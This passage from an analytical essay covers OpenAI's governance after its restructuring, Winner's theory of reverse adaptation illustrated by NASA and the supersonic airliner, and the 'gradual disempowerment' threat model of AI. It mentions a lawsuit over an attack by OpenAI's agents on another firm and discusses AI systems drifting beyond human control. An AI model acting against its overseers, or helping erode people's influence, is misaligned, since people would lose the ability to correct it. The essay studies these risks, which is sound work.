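Critics disagreed about how much the states had achieved. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counted 20 concessions and called the result a substantial improvement on the first plan, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit had only "illusory" control, because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The board arguably tried to do so in 2023, but its failure supports his point.

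None of the conditions makes the staff easier to replace or stops a rival from hiring them. The safety committee may still have a better chance of prevailing than the old board did, because employees are less likely to resign over a delayed product than over the loss of a chief executive they support.

### Musk's lawsuit and the position in late 2026

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million, sued in 2024. He argued that Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charity by turning it into a business, and that Microsoft had helped them. Much of the testimony about Altman's dismissal comes from the trial in the spring of 2026.

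On May 18, after two hours of deliberation, a nine-person advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The judge accepted the finding. According to the Daily Journal, the jurors also found that the claim against Microsoft came too late, and they did not decide whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. Musk said he would appeal.

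The verdict leaves the attorneys general as the main outside check on the nonprofit. In November 2026 California sued the company and the Foundation over an attack by OpenAI's agents on another firm. The suit relied on the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, so it may not settle the Foundation's duties to its mission.

Mostly the same people still run the Foundation and the company. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), an audit by critics of the restructuring, counts eleven Foundation directors, nine of whom also sit on the company's board. The exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. Overruling the company's board takes six votes, so Kolter and Christiano would have to persuade at least four of the other directors to vote against their own board. Two bank chiefs joined both boards in July,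 and Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* that the company might sell shares to the public in 2027.

The Foundation also has far more money at stake than the old nonprofit did. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports its holdings at the end of 2025, of which about $140 billion was shares it already owned. If stopping a dangerous model lowered the share price by a tenth, those shares would lose about $14 billion, more than 300 times what the Foundation gave in grants in 2025. A director could sincerely believe that the money would do more good than delaying the model would.

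Stokel-Walker explains that Altman or someone he designates ordinarily decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The safety committee can overrule that decision, but first it has to learn enough about the model to know that it should.

Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, is controlled differently. When it sold shares to the public in November 2026, its founders kept 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters. A separate trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that this was "a gamble of sorts" on the trustees' character. He also said he had seen nothing in the prospectus that explicitly requires the company to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model.

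## Winner's reverse adaptation and NASA after the Moon landings

OpenAI's founders started with a purpose and later changed the organization to pay for it. Winner (1977) argued in *Autonomous Technology* that large organizations often go further and change their purpose to suit what they have already built. He called this reverse adaptation, the adjustment of human ends "to match the character of the available means".

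Winner took his subject from Berkeley in December 1964, where he heard a speaker tell protesting students to put their bodies on the gears of the machine and make it stop. This was close to Mumford's advice to walk out. But Winner came to see a difficulty with it, because people often feel affection for the institutions they are fighting.

### From tools to systems

Someone who wants to hang a picture chooses a hammer, drives in a nail and checks whether the picture stays up. The purpose comes first, and it determines which tool to use and what counts as success. Winner thought most people still imagined technology this way, although few of the large systems they rely on work like that. A person who switches on a lamp had no part in deciding what the electricity network is for, how it is designed or who runs it.

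Means can change ends without anybody intending it. College entrance exams were meant to measure education, but in the 1970s American schools were changing what they taught to suit the exams. Many high-school students spent much of their last year practicing for the multiple-choice tests, and an official of the testing organization said teachers had warned that they wouldn't require writing if the exams didn't.

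Winner's main argument is about large organizations that depend on one another. A power company needs fuel, customers, permits and other companies' lines, and if one of these fails, the whole system may stop. He called such a breakdown apraxia, the medical term for losing the ability to make coordinated movements. Managers therefore try to control whatever they depend on, as Galbraith had said. They also depend on the system's purpose staying the same. Voters or customers who change their minds can ruin a plan that takes ten years and costs billions of dollars, so managers have the same reason to control the purpose as the fuel supply.

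Winner often wrote of systems "deciding" to do this. He explained that these systems were large groups of people and machines, with the people "fully present, acting, and thinking", so his argument doesn't require machines to have wills.

### Five ways to control a purpose

Winner described five patterns. The first is to control the market. Here he relied on Galbraith's account of how big companies secure their supplies, prices and sales, which is also the source of his examples, such as General Motors and U.S. Steel.

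The second is to control the politicians and officials who make the rules. He wrote that railroads, oil companies and public utilities had all done this, and that Standard Oil was spending millions to fight laws against pollution. He thought the best examples were public agencies, such as the Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and harbors.

In the third pattern, an organization that has finished its job looks for a new one. Winner's leading example was NASA after it had put astronauts on the Moon.

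The fourth is to shape what people want, mostly through advertising. Winner didn't call the resulting wants false. Someone who says he must have an automatic garage door opener does want one. But if the manufacturer created that want, the want can't be an independent check on what the manufacturer produces.

The fifth is to discover a crisis. When interest in new weapons faded, Winner wrote, the Department of Defense could always find intelligence that a "gap" had opened between America and its enemies. The most famous gap supports him. During the 1960 election campaign, John F. Kennedy warned that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles, but by the end of 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the United States was well ahead. A shortage can serve the same purpose. Power companies warned of an energy crisis while they were spending millions to advertise appliances that used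 a lot of electricity. Winner accepted that a shortage might be genuine, but he objected that the people who announced it often held nearly all the information about it.

To find out how common this was, Winner suggested measuring how much of the federal budget, or of consumers' yearly spending, goes to ends that people chose and how much to needs that the systems created. He wrote that it was not his purpose to perform such tests, and they would have been very hard to carry out. A family's electricity bill covers lighting and also the power for an appliance that the electric company persuaded them to buy, and nobody can divide the bill without first deciding which wants are the family's own.

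### NASA looks for a new mission

Winner claimed that NASA's underlying argument for any project it proposed was that the team that had reached the Moon must not break up. He summed up the agency's attitude as "Give the system something to do. Anything."

*The Space Shuttle Decision* (Heppenheimer 1999), a history published by NASA, largely bears this out. In 1969 the agency's head, Thomas Paine, wanted to send astronauts to Mars on nuclear rockets. He expected to build space stations first, along with a reusable shuttle to carry people and supplies to them. Nixon's budget director cut a billion dollars from Paine's request, which ended the Mars plan. In 1970 both houses of Congress nearly killed the station and the shuttle. NASA then shelved the station but went on with the shuttle, even though the shuttle had been meant to serve the station.

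NASA now needed other things for the shuttle to carry. The government had canceled the Air Force's two main programs for putting military astronauts in space, and the Air Force was interested in a cheaper way to launch spy satellites. NASA promised to design the shuttle to the Air Force's requirements and to pay for all of its development. In return, the Air Force gave NASA the political support it needed in Congress. Heppenheimer thinks these terms show how desperate NASA was.

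NASA also argued that a reusable vehicle would save money. In his chapter on Nixon in *The Space Shuttle Decision*, Heppenheimer quotes a December 1971 memo from the budget office to the president. The most ambitious design would have cost about $12 billion to develop and $5 million per launch, and the simplest $3 billion to develop and $30 million per launch. The ambitious design would therefore have saved $25 million per launch, and would have needed 360 launches to recover its extra $9 billion in development costs, even without counting interest. The need for so many launches gave NASA a strong reason to put as many satellites as possible on the shuttle, and it planned to replace all the country's other rockets. NASA was looking for a new mission and, as in Winner's first pattern, trying to remove its competitors.

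But NASA couldn't control the people who paid for it. Heppenheimer writes that in May 1971 the budget office proposed to limit NASA's spending to a peak of $3.2 billion over the next five years. NASA had to give up its plan for two fully reusable stages and look for a design that cost half as much to develop. When it found one, budget officials argued that it could save even more. They wanted a cargo bay of 10 by 30 feet instead of 15 by 60. The smaller bay had less than a quarter of the volume but could have handled about 80 percent of the payloads. Nixon at first accepted the smaller version. NASA's new head, James Fletcher, kept fighting for the larger one, and the budget director, George Shultz, finally took his side.

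In its 1972 fact sheet *Space Shuttle*, NASA promised to develop the vehicle for about $5.5 billion and have it in service before 1980. The shuttle first flew in April 1981. It never made more than nine flights in a year, although NASA had planned for around fifty, and the average flight cost more than $1 billion in recent prices. In 1984 President Reagan approved a space station, which eventually gave the shuttle the destination it had lost in 1970.

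Nixon's staff had meanwhile been looking for other work for aerospace engineers. Congress had just stopped the supersonic airliner program, which William Magruder had run, and Nixon's adviser John Ehrlichman recalled the president's instruction to "find something good for Magruder to do". In the second half of 1971, Magruder collected proposals for high-speed trains, two-way television and underground nuclear explosions to release natural gas. This was almost pure reverse adaptation, because the White House had the experts first and then looked for a problem. But the train proposal alone involved several thousand local governments, and four senior officials turned down everything Magruder had collected. According to the National Space Society's chapter, Nixon instead gave the aerospace industry an election-year gift by letting it stay in aerospace.

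The gift was much smaller than what the industry had lost. About 411,000 people worked on NASA's programs in 1965, most of them for contractors, but only 124,000 did in 1977. Between 1966 and 1977, NASA's budget fell by at least half after inflation, and its share of federal spending fell from 4.4 percent to about 1 percent.

Winner's theory therefore describes what NASA wanted much better than what it got. He had suggested that if a system society considers important needs a new purpose to survive, people will support that purpose whatever its merits. The government refused to pay for a Mars mission, the space station and the fully reusable shuttle, and approved a cheaper shuttle after two years of argument. A defender of Winner could reply that NASA never supplied anything people needed every day. Winner did expect systems that provide power or water to make the greatest demands on society,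 but he chose NASA as an example himself.

NASA didn't keep much of its old machinery either. It stopped making the Saturn V, the rocket that had taken astronauts to the Moon, and put the leftover ones on display. But it kept most of its research centers and a core of experienced staff, which Galbraith would have expected its managers to protect.

### The March of Dimes after polio

The American charity now called the March of Dimes faced a similar problem in 1955. President Franklin Roosevelt had founded it in 1938 to fight polio, and volunteers across the country raised money for it. In 1954 about 1.8 million schoolchildren took part in a trial of Jonas Salk's vaccine. The government licensed the vaccine on April 12, 1955, the day the researchers announced that it worked, and new polio cases soon fell from tens of thousands a year to very few.

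In July 1958 the president of the March of Dimes, Basil O'Connor, announced a new mission, birth defects. According to the charity's own history, he had been preparing for a new mission for five years, so he must have started about two years before anyone knew that the vaccine worked. The charity's leaders had an excellent fundraising organization and looked for a disease to use it on.

The March of Dimes took a while to find a mission that donors cared about. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Marching to a Different Mission* explains that the charity first broadened its mission and lost donations, volunteers and public support. It recovered after it concentrated on birth defects. By 1998 it had an income of $181.3 million, according to the encyclopedia entry *March of Dimes*.

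This organization clearly chose an end to fit its means, but it's hard to call the outcome bad. Birth defects are a serious problem, and Winner made clear that he wasn't arguing that reverse adaptation is inherently wrong. The donors also kept an independent say, since they had no duty to support O'Connor's choice and stopped giving when they disliked the first version of it.

NASA and the March of Dimes are a biased sample because both still exist, and organizations that close are easier to forget. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which had set American air fares since 1938, closed at the start of 1985. The economist Alfred Kahn, its chairman in the late 1970s, had helped persuade Congress to end its control of fares, over the objections of most large airlines.

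### Why Winner disagreed with Ellul about the state

Ellul expected the state to end up coordinating every large technical system. Winner thought this didn't follow, because if big organizations can control their markets and regulators, they can also resist a central planner. The closer the state came to controlling everything, the more it would have to deal with a few very powerful organizations, each with good reason to stay independent. Winner expected these organizations to ask the state for money and favorable rules while continuing to run their own affairs.

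Winner also thought that whether experts were in charge mattered less than Ellul and Galbraith believed. A senator who knows nothing about engineering can see that a city needs electricity and that closing a factory eliminates jobs, and will usually vote accordingly. Galbraith had hoped that university scientists and teachers would restrain the specialists who run large corporations. Winner mocked this hope, pointing out that Galbraith's own book showed how much most of these academics depended on corporate and government money, with exceptions in fields such as classics.

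The shuttle's history partly supports Winner against Ellul. NASA and the Air Force, two large organizations with separate aims, settled many of the shuttle's main requirements between themselves, and no central planner designed a national space program. But the state was stronger than Winner's account suggests. Budget officials could control NASA without understanding rocket engines, because they could refuse to fund it.

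A limit on development spending favored designs that were cheap to build but expensive to fly, as the budget office's own figures showed. The officials lowered the development cost, but later governments had to pay for the more expensive flights.

### The Kaiser and the railway timetable

People can also lose control of a system because nobody understands enough of it. In 1966 analysts working for the Pentagon reported that American bombing had had no measurable direct effect on North Vietnam's ability to fight in the South. Intelligence staff had counted the bridges and railroad tracks destroyed but hadn't systematically connected those counts with what the enemy could still do. The analysts recommended a barrier of sensors and new weapons instead, and added that the North Vietnamese would eventually overcome that too. Winner thought the analysts had simply moved on to the next round of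 technology.

Winner's example of a system that its own commander couldn't stop comes from the start of the First World War. Germany planned to attack France quickly in the west and deal with Russia afterwards. On August 1, 1914, Kaiser Wilhelm II heard from his ambassador in London that Britain might keep France neutral. He told his chief of staff, General Helmuth von Moltke, to stop the western attack and send the army east. Moltke answered that "it cannot be done". According to figures Winner quotes from the historian Barbara Tuchman, a single army corps needed 140 trains for its men, horses and guns, and as many again for supplies. Germany's 40 corps therefore needed about 11,200 trains, and Moltke said the arrangements had taken a year to work out.

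But Tuchman also gave evidence that Moltke was wrong. General von Staab, the head of the army's railway division, was furious when he learned after the war what Moltke had said, and wrote a book to refute it. According to Tuchman's summary, quoted on the website Weapons and Warfare, Staab claimed he could have had four of the seven armies in the east by August 15, leaving three to defend the west. The military historian Peter Tsouras writes that Staab published the book in 1925 and put the number of men at a million.

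Staab was defending his department's reputation, so we shouldn't simply believe him. Tuchman mentioned pages of charts and graphs, but another reader, writing on Weapons and Warfare, found that Staab argued in general terms and left out the details of the eastern plan. The army had stopped updating its plan for a large eastern deployment in 1913. If it had no alternative in August 1914, that was because its leaders had decided not to keep one.

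The timing also counts against Moltke's claim that it was too late. *The Kaiser's Order for German Mobilization (August 1, 1914)*, in German History in Documents and Images, set August 2 as the first day of mobilization, so most of those trains hadn't left when he said this. That evening the Kaiser had an aide order a division not to enter Luxembourg. He let the advance go ahead a few hours later, after a telegram from King George V showed that the British offer had been a misunderstanding.

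Winner knew of the evidence that someone could have halted the plan, but replied that this didn't help the Kaiser, who didn't know enough to overrule his general, Moltke. That is a fair point, but it means the obstacle was the Kaiser's dependence on Moltke's word. He was in the same position as the president of General Electric, who couldn't tell whether his engineers were right about the toaster. A second opinion from Staab might have removed that dependence.

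### Spreading the blame

Large organizations also make it hard to hold anyone responsible. Winner discussed Adolf Eichmann, who organized the trains that took Jews to the Nazi death camps and whose lawyer called him a small cog in a vast system. Winner compared him with Lieutenant William Calley, whose soldiers murdered hundreds of Vietnamese villagers at My Lai in 1968. Calley's defense was that he was only a minor part of the army, while his superiors said they didn't know what was happening in the field. Winner noticed that being close to the crime and being far from it both served as excuses, which left everyone safe "except the victims".

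The courts accepted this excuse less than he feared. Israel executed Eichmann in 1962, and an American court-martial convicted Calley of murder in 1971. But Calley served only about three years, mostly under house arrest. The excuse mostly worked for his superiors, and no court convicted any of them for the massacre.

Winner found similar reasoning in early research on artificial intelligence. The computer scientist Arthur Samuel, who wrote a program that learned to play checkers, had argued that computers do only what people instruct them to do. Marvin Minsky of MIT answered that a programmer can set up an evolving program without understanding its limits, and so doesn't have full responsibility or credit for what it does. Winner asked what would prevent such a program from becoming lethal. If Minsky was right, the programmer couldn't prevent it and wouldn't be fully to blame.

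But a person who can't predict what something will do is still responsible for letting it loose. In many places, someone who keeps a tiger has to pay for any harm it does if it escapes, even if the owner was careful and couldn't have predicted what it would do. This rule is harder to apply to a program that one company wrote, another runs and a customer instructs, because each of them can blame the other two.

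### Who is behind the system

A theory about systems can provide the same kind of excuse by hiding the people who make the decisions. Winner knew Marxists would make this objection. They would say that what he called reverse adaptation was really the power of the ruling class, whose members adjust society's apparent needs to their own interests "so deftly as to make the whole arrangement seem necessary".

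Winner replied that whoever runs large technical systems, whatever their class, will have to take roughly the same steps to keep them going. His evidence was the Soviet Union. Shortly before the October 1917 revolution, Lenin promised that workers would take turns at running things. In 1918 he told Russians to study the methods of the American engineer Frederick Taylor, who timed workers' movements to get more out of them. In Winner's view, the Soviet Union became productive and militarily strong but failed completely to put workers in control or abolish classes. The pattern of work in the factories hardly changed under their new owners.

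This shows that a new ruling class doesn't necessarily run factories differently, but not that the factories left Lenin no choice. He admired Taylor's methods, and his party had political reasons for not letting workers run the economy. Winner admitted that war, economic crisis and the leaders' personalities also mattered, and that it would be absurd to explain Soviet policy by technology alone.

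The shuttle is a better test because people in the same office looked at the same figures and disagreed. Budget staff wanted the small version and their director chose the large one, so it mattered who was in charge. Class interest doesn't explain everything either. Nixon helped the aerospace companies in 1972, but if their owners had been running space policy, they would hardly have let NASA's contracts shrink so much beforehand.

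The Marxists' suspicion is still useful when somebody claims that a system leaves no choice. According to German History in Documents and Images' *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*, Moltke thought a two-front war was inevitable and was pressing for early mobilization against Russia. He wrote to the chancellor on July 29, three days before he told the Kaiser that nobody could change the timetable. The historian Annika Mombauer writes that the General Staff and the War Ministry were elated once mobilization began, and that officers congratulated one another in the corridors.

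## The American supersonic airliner that Congress stopped in 1971

In March 1971 Congress stopped paying for an American supersonic airliner, and Boeing never finished it. President Nixon had told Americans in September 1969, "The supersonic transport is going to be built," and said the only question was whether people would fly in American ones or in other countries'.

Nixon was appealing to the technological imperative, a phrase with two meanings. It can mean that people will build whatever they can, which is close to Ellul's view that nobody really chooses the most efficient method. It can also mean that a technical system, once built, imposes needs that society has to meet. The airliner tests the first meaning.

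Galbraith had thought projects like this were almost immune from criticism. He argued that companies working on expensive technology need the government to carry the costs, and that most people had come to see this as a proper job for government. In the first edition of his book, he gave public investment in supersonic travel as an example of something above criticism. In a footnote to a later edition, he recalled this and conceded that "the tendency to such questioning has increased".

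### A race with Concorde

Britain and France agreed in November 1962 to build a supersonic airliner, Concorde. The following June, Pan American World Airways reserved six. A day later, President Kennedy announced that the United States would build a better one. *Congress and the supersonic transport, 1960-1971* (Bell, 1974) describes how Kennedy wanted manufacturers to pay a quarter of the development costs, and how President Johnson's administration cut their share to a tenth after they objected. In this respect, the companies behaved as Galbraith would have expected.

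Kennedy had told Congress that the government might stop the project if engineers couldn't solve the technical problems, if the aircraft wouldn't be profitable, or if its sonic boom disturbed people too much. All three were true by 1969, according to *The Supersonic Transport*, a chapter of the 1974 book *Advice and Dissent* by the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel.

Boeing had won the contract at the end of 1966 with a design whose wings pivoted, spreading out for takeoff and folding back for high speed. The pivots and the structure around them were too heavy, so Boeing abandoned the design in 1968. The fixed-wing design that replaced it weighed 750,000 pounds, more than twice Kennedy's target.

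The extra weight made the sonic boom worse. For as long as an aircraft flies faster than sound, it trails a shock wave along a strip of ground up to 50 miles wide, and everyone in the strip hears a bang. Kennedy's proposal had allowed a jump in air pressure of 1.5 pounds per square foot at cruising speed and 2 during acceleration. The new design would produce about 2 at cruising speed and 3.5 during acceleration. The proposal had likened 2.5 to "close range thunder or explosion".

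In 1964 the government tested how people would react to sonic booms by flying fighter jets over Oklahoma City eight times a day for several months. The booms averaged 1.3 pounds per square foot, weaker than the airliner's would have been, and none came at night. Heppenheimer reports that 90 percent of residents polled in the first three months thought they could live with the booms, but only 73 percent did by the end, even though the city had a large aviation industry. The next January, while the program's director was telling reporters in New Mexico that many claims for boom damage were spurious, a low-flying jet broke the windows where he was speaking.

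Nixon ordered two reviews of the airliner when he took office. Both were unfavorable, and the physicist Richard Garwin's panel recommended that the government end its support. Nixon continued the program anyway, and his administration kept Garwin's report secret until August 1971, after Congress had stopped the program.

### The votes of 1970 and 1971

Boeing, the engine maker General Electric, much of organized labor and the White House defended the airliner, promising jobs, exports and national prestige. Unions and companies jointly bought newspaper advertisements with a picture of the Soviet Union's supersonic airliner, "the best that rubles could buy".

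The organized opposition began in 1967 with William Shurcliff, a physicist in Massachusetts who ran the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom from his home. He addressed its newsletters with a machine he had built from wood, rubber bands and a bicycle handlebar grip. The league never had more than a few thousand members, but larger environmental groups joined the campaign. Some members of Congress had separate reasons to vote no, because they disliked subsidies or wanted the money for other things.

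Some of the environmental warnings were very uncertain. The aircraft would have flown in the stratosphere, where exhaust can stay for years. Some scientists feared that the exhaust would damage the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light. The atmospheric physicist James McDonald estimated that a large fleet would cause 10,000 additional cases of skin cancer a year in the United States. William Kellogg, a scientist who supported the program, suggested describing the same number as one person in 20,000.

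The economic case was easier to check. The advertisements promised 150,000 jobs, but the economist Wassily Leontief expected fewer than 3,000 in the near future. Supporters said the government would recover its money once Boeing had sold 300 aircraft, but according to HistoryNet, airlines had reserved 122. Pan American and TWA had paid $100,000 for each reservation, about a quarter of one percent of an aircraft's expected price of $40 million. Paul Volcker, then a Treasury official, thought the airliner would worsen the country's balance of payments unless foreign supersonic airliners succeeded. Opponents pointed out that Americans who flew abroad on it would spend their dollars there.

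Supporters also argued that stopping would waste the money the government had already spent. The economist Paul Samuelson objected to this reasoning, telling senators that if having spent $800 million was a good reason to continue, having spent $1.8 billion would be an even better one.

In May 1970 the House rejected an amendment to remove the program's funding, by 102 votes to 86. Fewer than half the members took part, and nobody recorded how each of them voted. In December the Senate voted 52 to 41 to cut off the money, and the two houses compromised by paying for a few more months. When the House voted again on March 18, 1971, a new rule let members demand a record of each person's vote. 420 members took part, and they voted 217 to 203 against the program.

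The Senate was to vote six days later. Time reported that Nixon telephoned John Sherman Cooper of Kentucky, one of two undecided Republicans, to plead for his support. Cooper voted no, and the program lost 51 to 46. In May the House tried to revive it with $85 million meant for closing it down, but the Senate refused. The government had spent nearly $1 billion, and no American supersonic airliner had flown.

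In 1974 Bell wrote to 395 current and former members of Congress to ask why they had voted as they did. He concluded that neither the environmental nor the economic opposition could have won alone. Members who had switched to opposing the airliner mentioned its cost more often than the environment, and several still hoped that somebody would build one. Only a little over a quarter of the members sent useful replies, and they were recalling votes from three or four years earlier. But the House vote in March supports Bell's conclusion, because it was so close that the opponents needed every group they had. If seven of the members who voted no had voted yes, the vote would have been a tie and the funding would have survived.

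### Why Britain and France carried on

Galbraith's theory explains why the government started funding the airliner better than it explains why the government stopped. The companies, the unions and the president all wanted the project but failed to persuade the public that it served a social purpose. Galbraith accepted that society imposes some goals on corporations and corporations impose some on society, but he gave no way to predict which side would prevail.

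Several things made this program unusually easy to stop. It depended on public money, which Congress had to approve every year. Its economics were doubtful, and its opponents were organized. Thousands of people were building the aircraft, but it had no passengers yet, so no business or family relied on flying on it.

Most of this was also true of Concorde. It used public money and had no passengers yet, and Shurcliff's league provided about a third of the support for the campaign against it in Britain. Concorde's economics were, if anything, worse. By one estimate it burned 0.58 pounds of fuel to carry each passenger a mile, while a full Boeing 747 burned 0.09. Mary Goldring, an editor at The Economist, told Congress in 1970 that Britain would have dropped out years before if it had considered only the costs. It stayed in because leaving meant breaking a treaty, losing face and losing 60,000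 jobs.

The comparison suggests that the yearly vote mattered most. Congress could cut the American airliner from a budget, whereas a British government that wanted to leave Concorde had to quarrel with France. We can't be sure from only two programs, but doubtful economics clearly isn't enough to stop a project.

Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, but only the British and French national airlines bought it, and they had 14 between them. The Soviet airliner carried passengers for about seven months. Nixon was right that other countries would build supersonic airliners, but wrong to think that the United States would lose much by not having one.

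Congress stopped the airliner by refusing to fund it, not by forbidding Boeing to build it. Boeing was deep in debt from developing the 747 and couldn't go on alone. Van Riper writes in *Supersonic Transport* that Boeing officials privately worried that a failure might bankrupt the company. If the airliner had looked profitable, private investors might have stepped in. The case therefore refutes the claim that people build whatever they can, but it leaves open the narrower claim that they build whatever they can sell at a profit.

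### Lists of technologies that people gave up

To test that second claim, we need technologies that were both feasible and attractive. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has collected possible examples, some of which he describes in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up work on radiological weapons, which spread radioactive dust. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. English investors neglected mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. Even the flying shuttle, which began Ellul's chain of inventions in spinning and weaving, appeared only in 1733, after people had been weaving for five thousand years.

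Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, gave a shorter list in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). One of her best examples is the genetic modification of people, which hardly any scientists have attempted, even though it could be very valuable to a country and no worldwide agreement forbids it. After a Chinese scientist announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls before birth, China sent him to prison for three years.

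These lists show that restraint happens, but not how often. Maas lists about 160 candidate cases and says that many need much more investigation. If people had considered 200 feasible and attractive technologies in all, 160 cases would mean that restraint was normal, but out of 20,000 they would be less than one percent. The lists could also leave out cases of restraint, since people forget weapons that nobody built.

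It is also hard to tell why people gave up a technology. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to local culture, saying that American buyers saw gasoline cars as more masculine and better for touring. But batteries stored far less energy than a tank of gasoline, which would have put off anyone planning a long drive. Grace mentions an American ban on vaccines against group A streptococcus, a bacterium that kills around half a million people a year. The ban ended in 2005, but twenty years later there was still no licensed vaccine, so the ban was probably not the only obstacle.

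A fairer test would follow all the technologies that experts at some date thought feasible and valuable. The history of nuclear weapons comes close to such a test, because historians have a fairly complete count of the countries that considered building them. Maas puts the number of programs at between 31 and 38, and only nine countries have the weapons today. So roughly seven in ten or more of the programs ended without a lasting arsenal, although the bomb is about as attractive to a government as any technology could be. Some of those governments had a powerful ally's protection instead. Their restraint also didn't rid the world of nuclear weapons, since one country is enough to keep a technology in existence.

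Maas was interested in these cases because of AI, but he was cautious about applying them to it. He thought people had found it easier to abandon projects that took many years, had an uncertain payoff and produced nothing useful along the way. The supersonic airliner was such a project, because Boeing had nothing to sell until the whole aircraft worked. AI companies, by contrast, can sell each model while they develop the next.

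### Supersonic flight returns

A believer in the technological imperative can reply that restraint only delays a technology. In January 2025 a small test aircraft built by the American company Boom Supersonic broke the sound barrier. That June President Trump ordered regulators to lift the early-1970s ban on civilian supersonic flight over land. Boom plans an airliner for 60 to 80 passengers and has taken orders from several airlines.

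But Boom's airliner differs from the one Congress rejected. Boeing's would have carried almost 300 people at close to three times the speed of sound. Boom's is much smaller, is meant to fly at 1.7 times the speed of sound, and is funded mostly with private money. Boom intends it to fly slowly enough over land that the shock wave bends upward and never reaches the ground. Even if this works, Americans will have had more than fifty years without daily booms from airliners. If defenders of the imperative count such a long delay, followed by a different aircraft, as confirming their view, then that view no longer predicts very much.

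### Aircraft already in use

The airliner's cancellation is much weaker evidence against the second meaning of the technological imperative, that existing systems impose needs, than against the first. Winner wrote that people had accepted the disruptions of new technology as inevitable because nobody asked whether there were other possibilities. In 1971 people did ask, while the public could still reject the airliner without giving up much.

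A country can stop a system that people already depend on, but this is much harder than refusing a new one and may take much longer. Congress cast its two decisive votes against the supersonic airliner, which nobody yet depended on, within a week of each other. Germany passed its first law to phase out nuclear power in 2002 but did not close its last plants until 2023, partly because something else had to supply the electricity.

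The people who feared supersonic airliners also had a problem with ordinary jets. Roman Pucinski, who in 1963 introduced the first bill in Congress against supersonic flight, represented a district beside Chicago's O'Hare airport, where jet noise already annoyed his constituents. His bill would have banned only supersonic airliners, which nobody had built yet, and not the jets already flying. In Los Angeles, where residents were suing over the noise, the airport kept its jets and spent many millions of dollars buying and removing nearby houses.

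## Whether organizations stay tied to people once they no longer need them

Germany took about two decades to close its nuclear plants, partly because people depended on the electricity. The plants' owners also needed people, including engineers to run the reactors, customers to pay the bills and voters to tolerate the risk. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that such needs are much of the reason companies and governments serve people, and that AI could remove these needs without any sudden takeover.

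### Six premises

The argument runs as follows:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People influence them partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't run without human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
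4. Where these systems already reward harmful behavior, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, as when a rich industry buys favorable laws.
6. If the systems drift far enough together, people could lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and perhaps even to stay alive.

Suppose an insurance company wants to reject thousands of valid claims. Today it needs clerks to send the letters. Some will refuse, one may call a newspaper, and others will quietly approve the claims anyway. If AI agents do the work and follow their instructions, the company doesn't need the clerks' cooperation. The directors may be no greedier than before, but they no longer face a restraint that nobody designed. Kulveit and colleagues think we underestimate such restraints because we have never seen a society without them.

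Taxes show how the trouble could spread even if no AI system disobeyed anyone. The American federal government gets more than four-fifths of its revenue from individual income taxes and payroll taxes, mostly on wages. If AI replaced most paid work, the government would have to tax AI companies instead. It would then have a reason to help those companies grow, and rules in their favor would let them replace more people. The people who lost their jobs could object, but by then many might get their news, advice and companionship from the same companies' AI products.

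Reliance on AI does not by itself show that people are permanently disempowered, though. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way of ever getting it back. A tax office's reliance on AI doesn't meet that standard if lawmakers can still change how the office works.

### What the older theories took for granted

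Kulveit and colleagues do not cite Mumford, Ellul, Galbraith or Winner. Their closest citation is a 2015 article on technological determinism, in which Allan Dafoe argues that economic and military competition pushes societies toward whatever technology makes them stronger. Ellul had said much the same about armies.

The older theories are about organizations that drift out of human control while people still staff them. Mumford's megamachine stops if its human parts refuse to work. Galbraith's corporation pursues security and growth because its specialists want careers. Winner's systems change society's ends through the actions of people. Gradual disempowerment starts when people no longer staff the organizations, so the older theories can't simply be extended to cover it.

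Galbraith's theory does offer a useful prediction, however. He thought power goes to whoever supplies what is hardest to replace, so if AI supplies expert knowledge cheaply, the specialists should lose the power they took from owners. OpenAI's staff could defeat their board in 2023 because the board couldn't replace them, but a board whose models did the research would have much less to fear from a walkout. By Galbraith's reasoning, power would pass to whoever controls the chips, the electricity and the models. If the controllers are people, as they may well be, power would be concentrated in a small group.

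### Being needed and having power

Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, whose governments get their money from oil or similar income and so depend less on taxpayers. The political scientist Michael Ross reported in 2001 that countries with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and reported in 2011 that growing oil income had not made them less democratic.

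Qatar doesn't fit the theory well. Its government hardly needs its citizens' taxes or most of their labor, yet it gives them free schooling, health care and well-paid public jobs. Migrants make up more than 90% of the workforce, and the economy would stop without them. But they have almost no political power, because employers can replace any one of them and the government can deport those who organize.

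So being needed gives people power only if they can withhold their work together, and people who aren't needed may still do well. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that Qatar has only a few hundred thousand citizens, who cost little to keep content, and that its rulers still need some of them as soldiers and officials. That answer is reasonable, but it makes the second premise weaker than it first appears. Dependence on human work is one of several things that tie rulers to people, and nobody knows how well the others would work without it.

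### Owners, voters and customers

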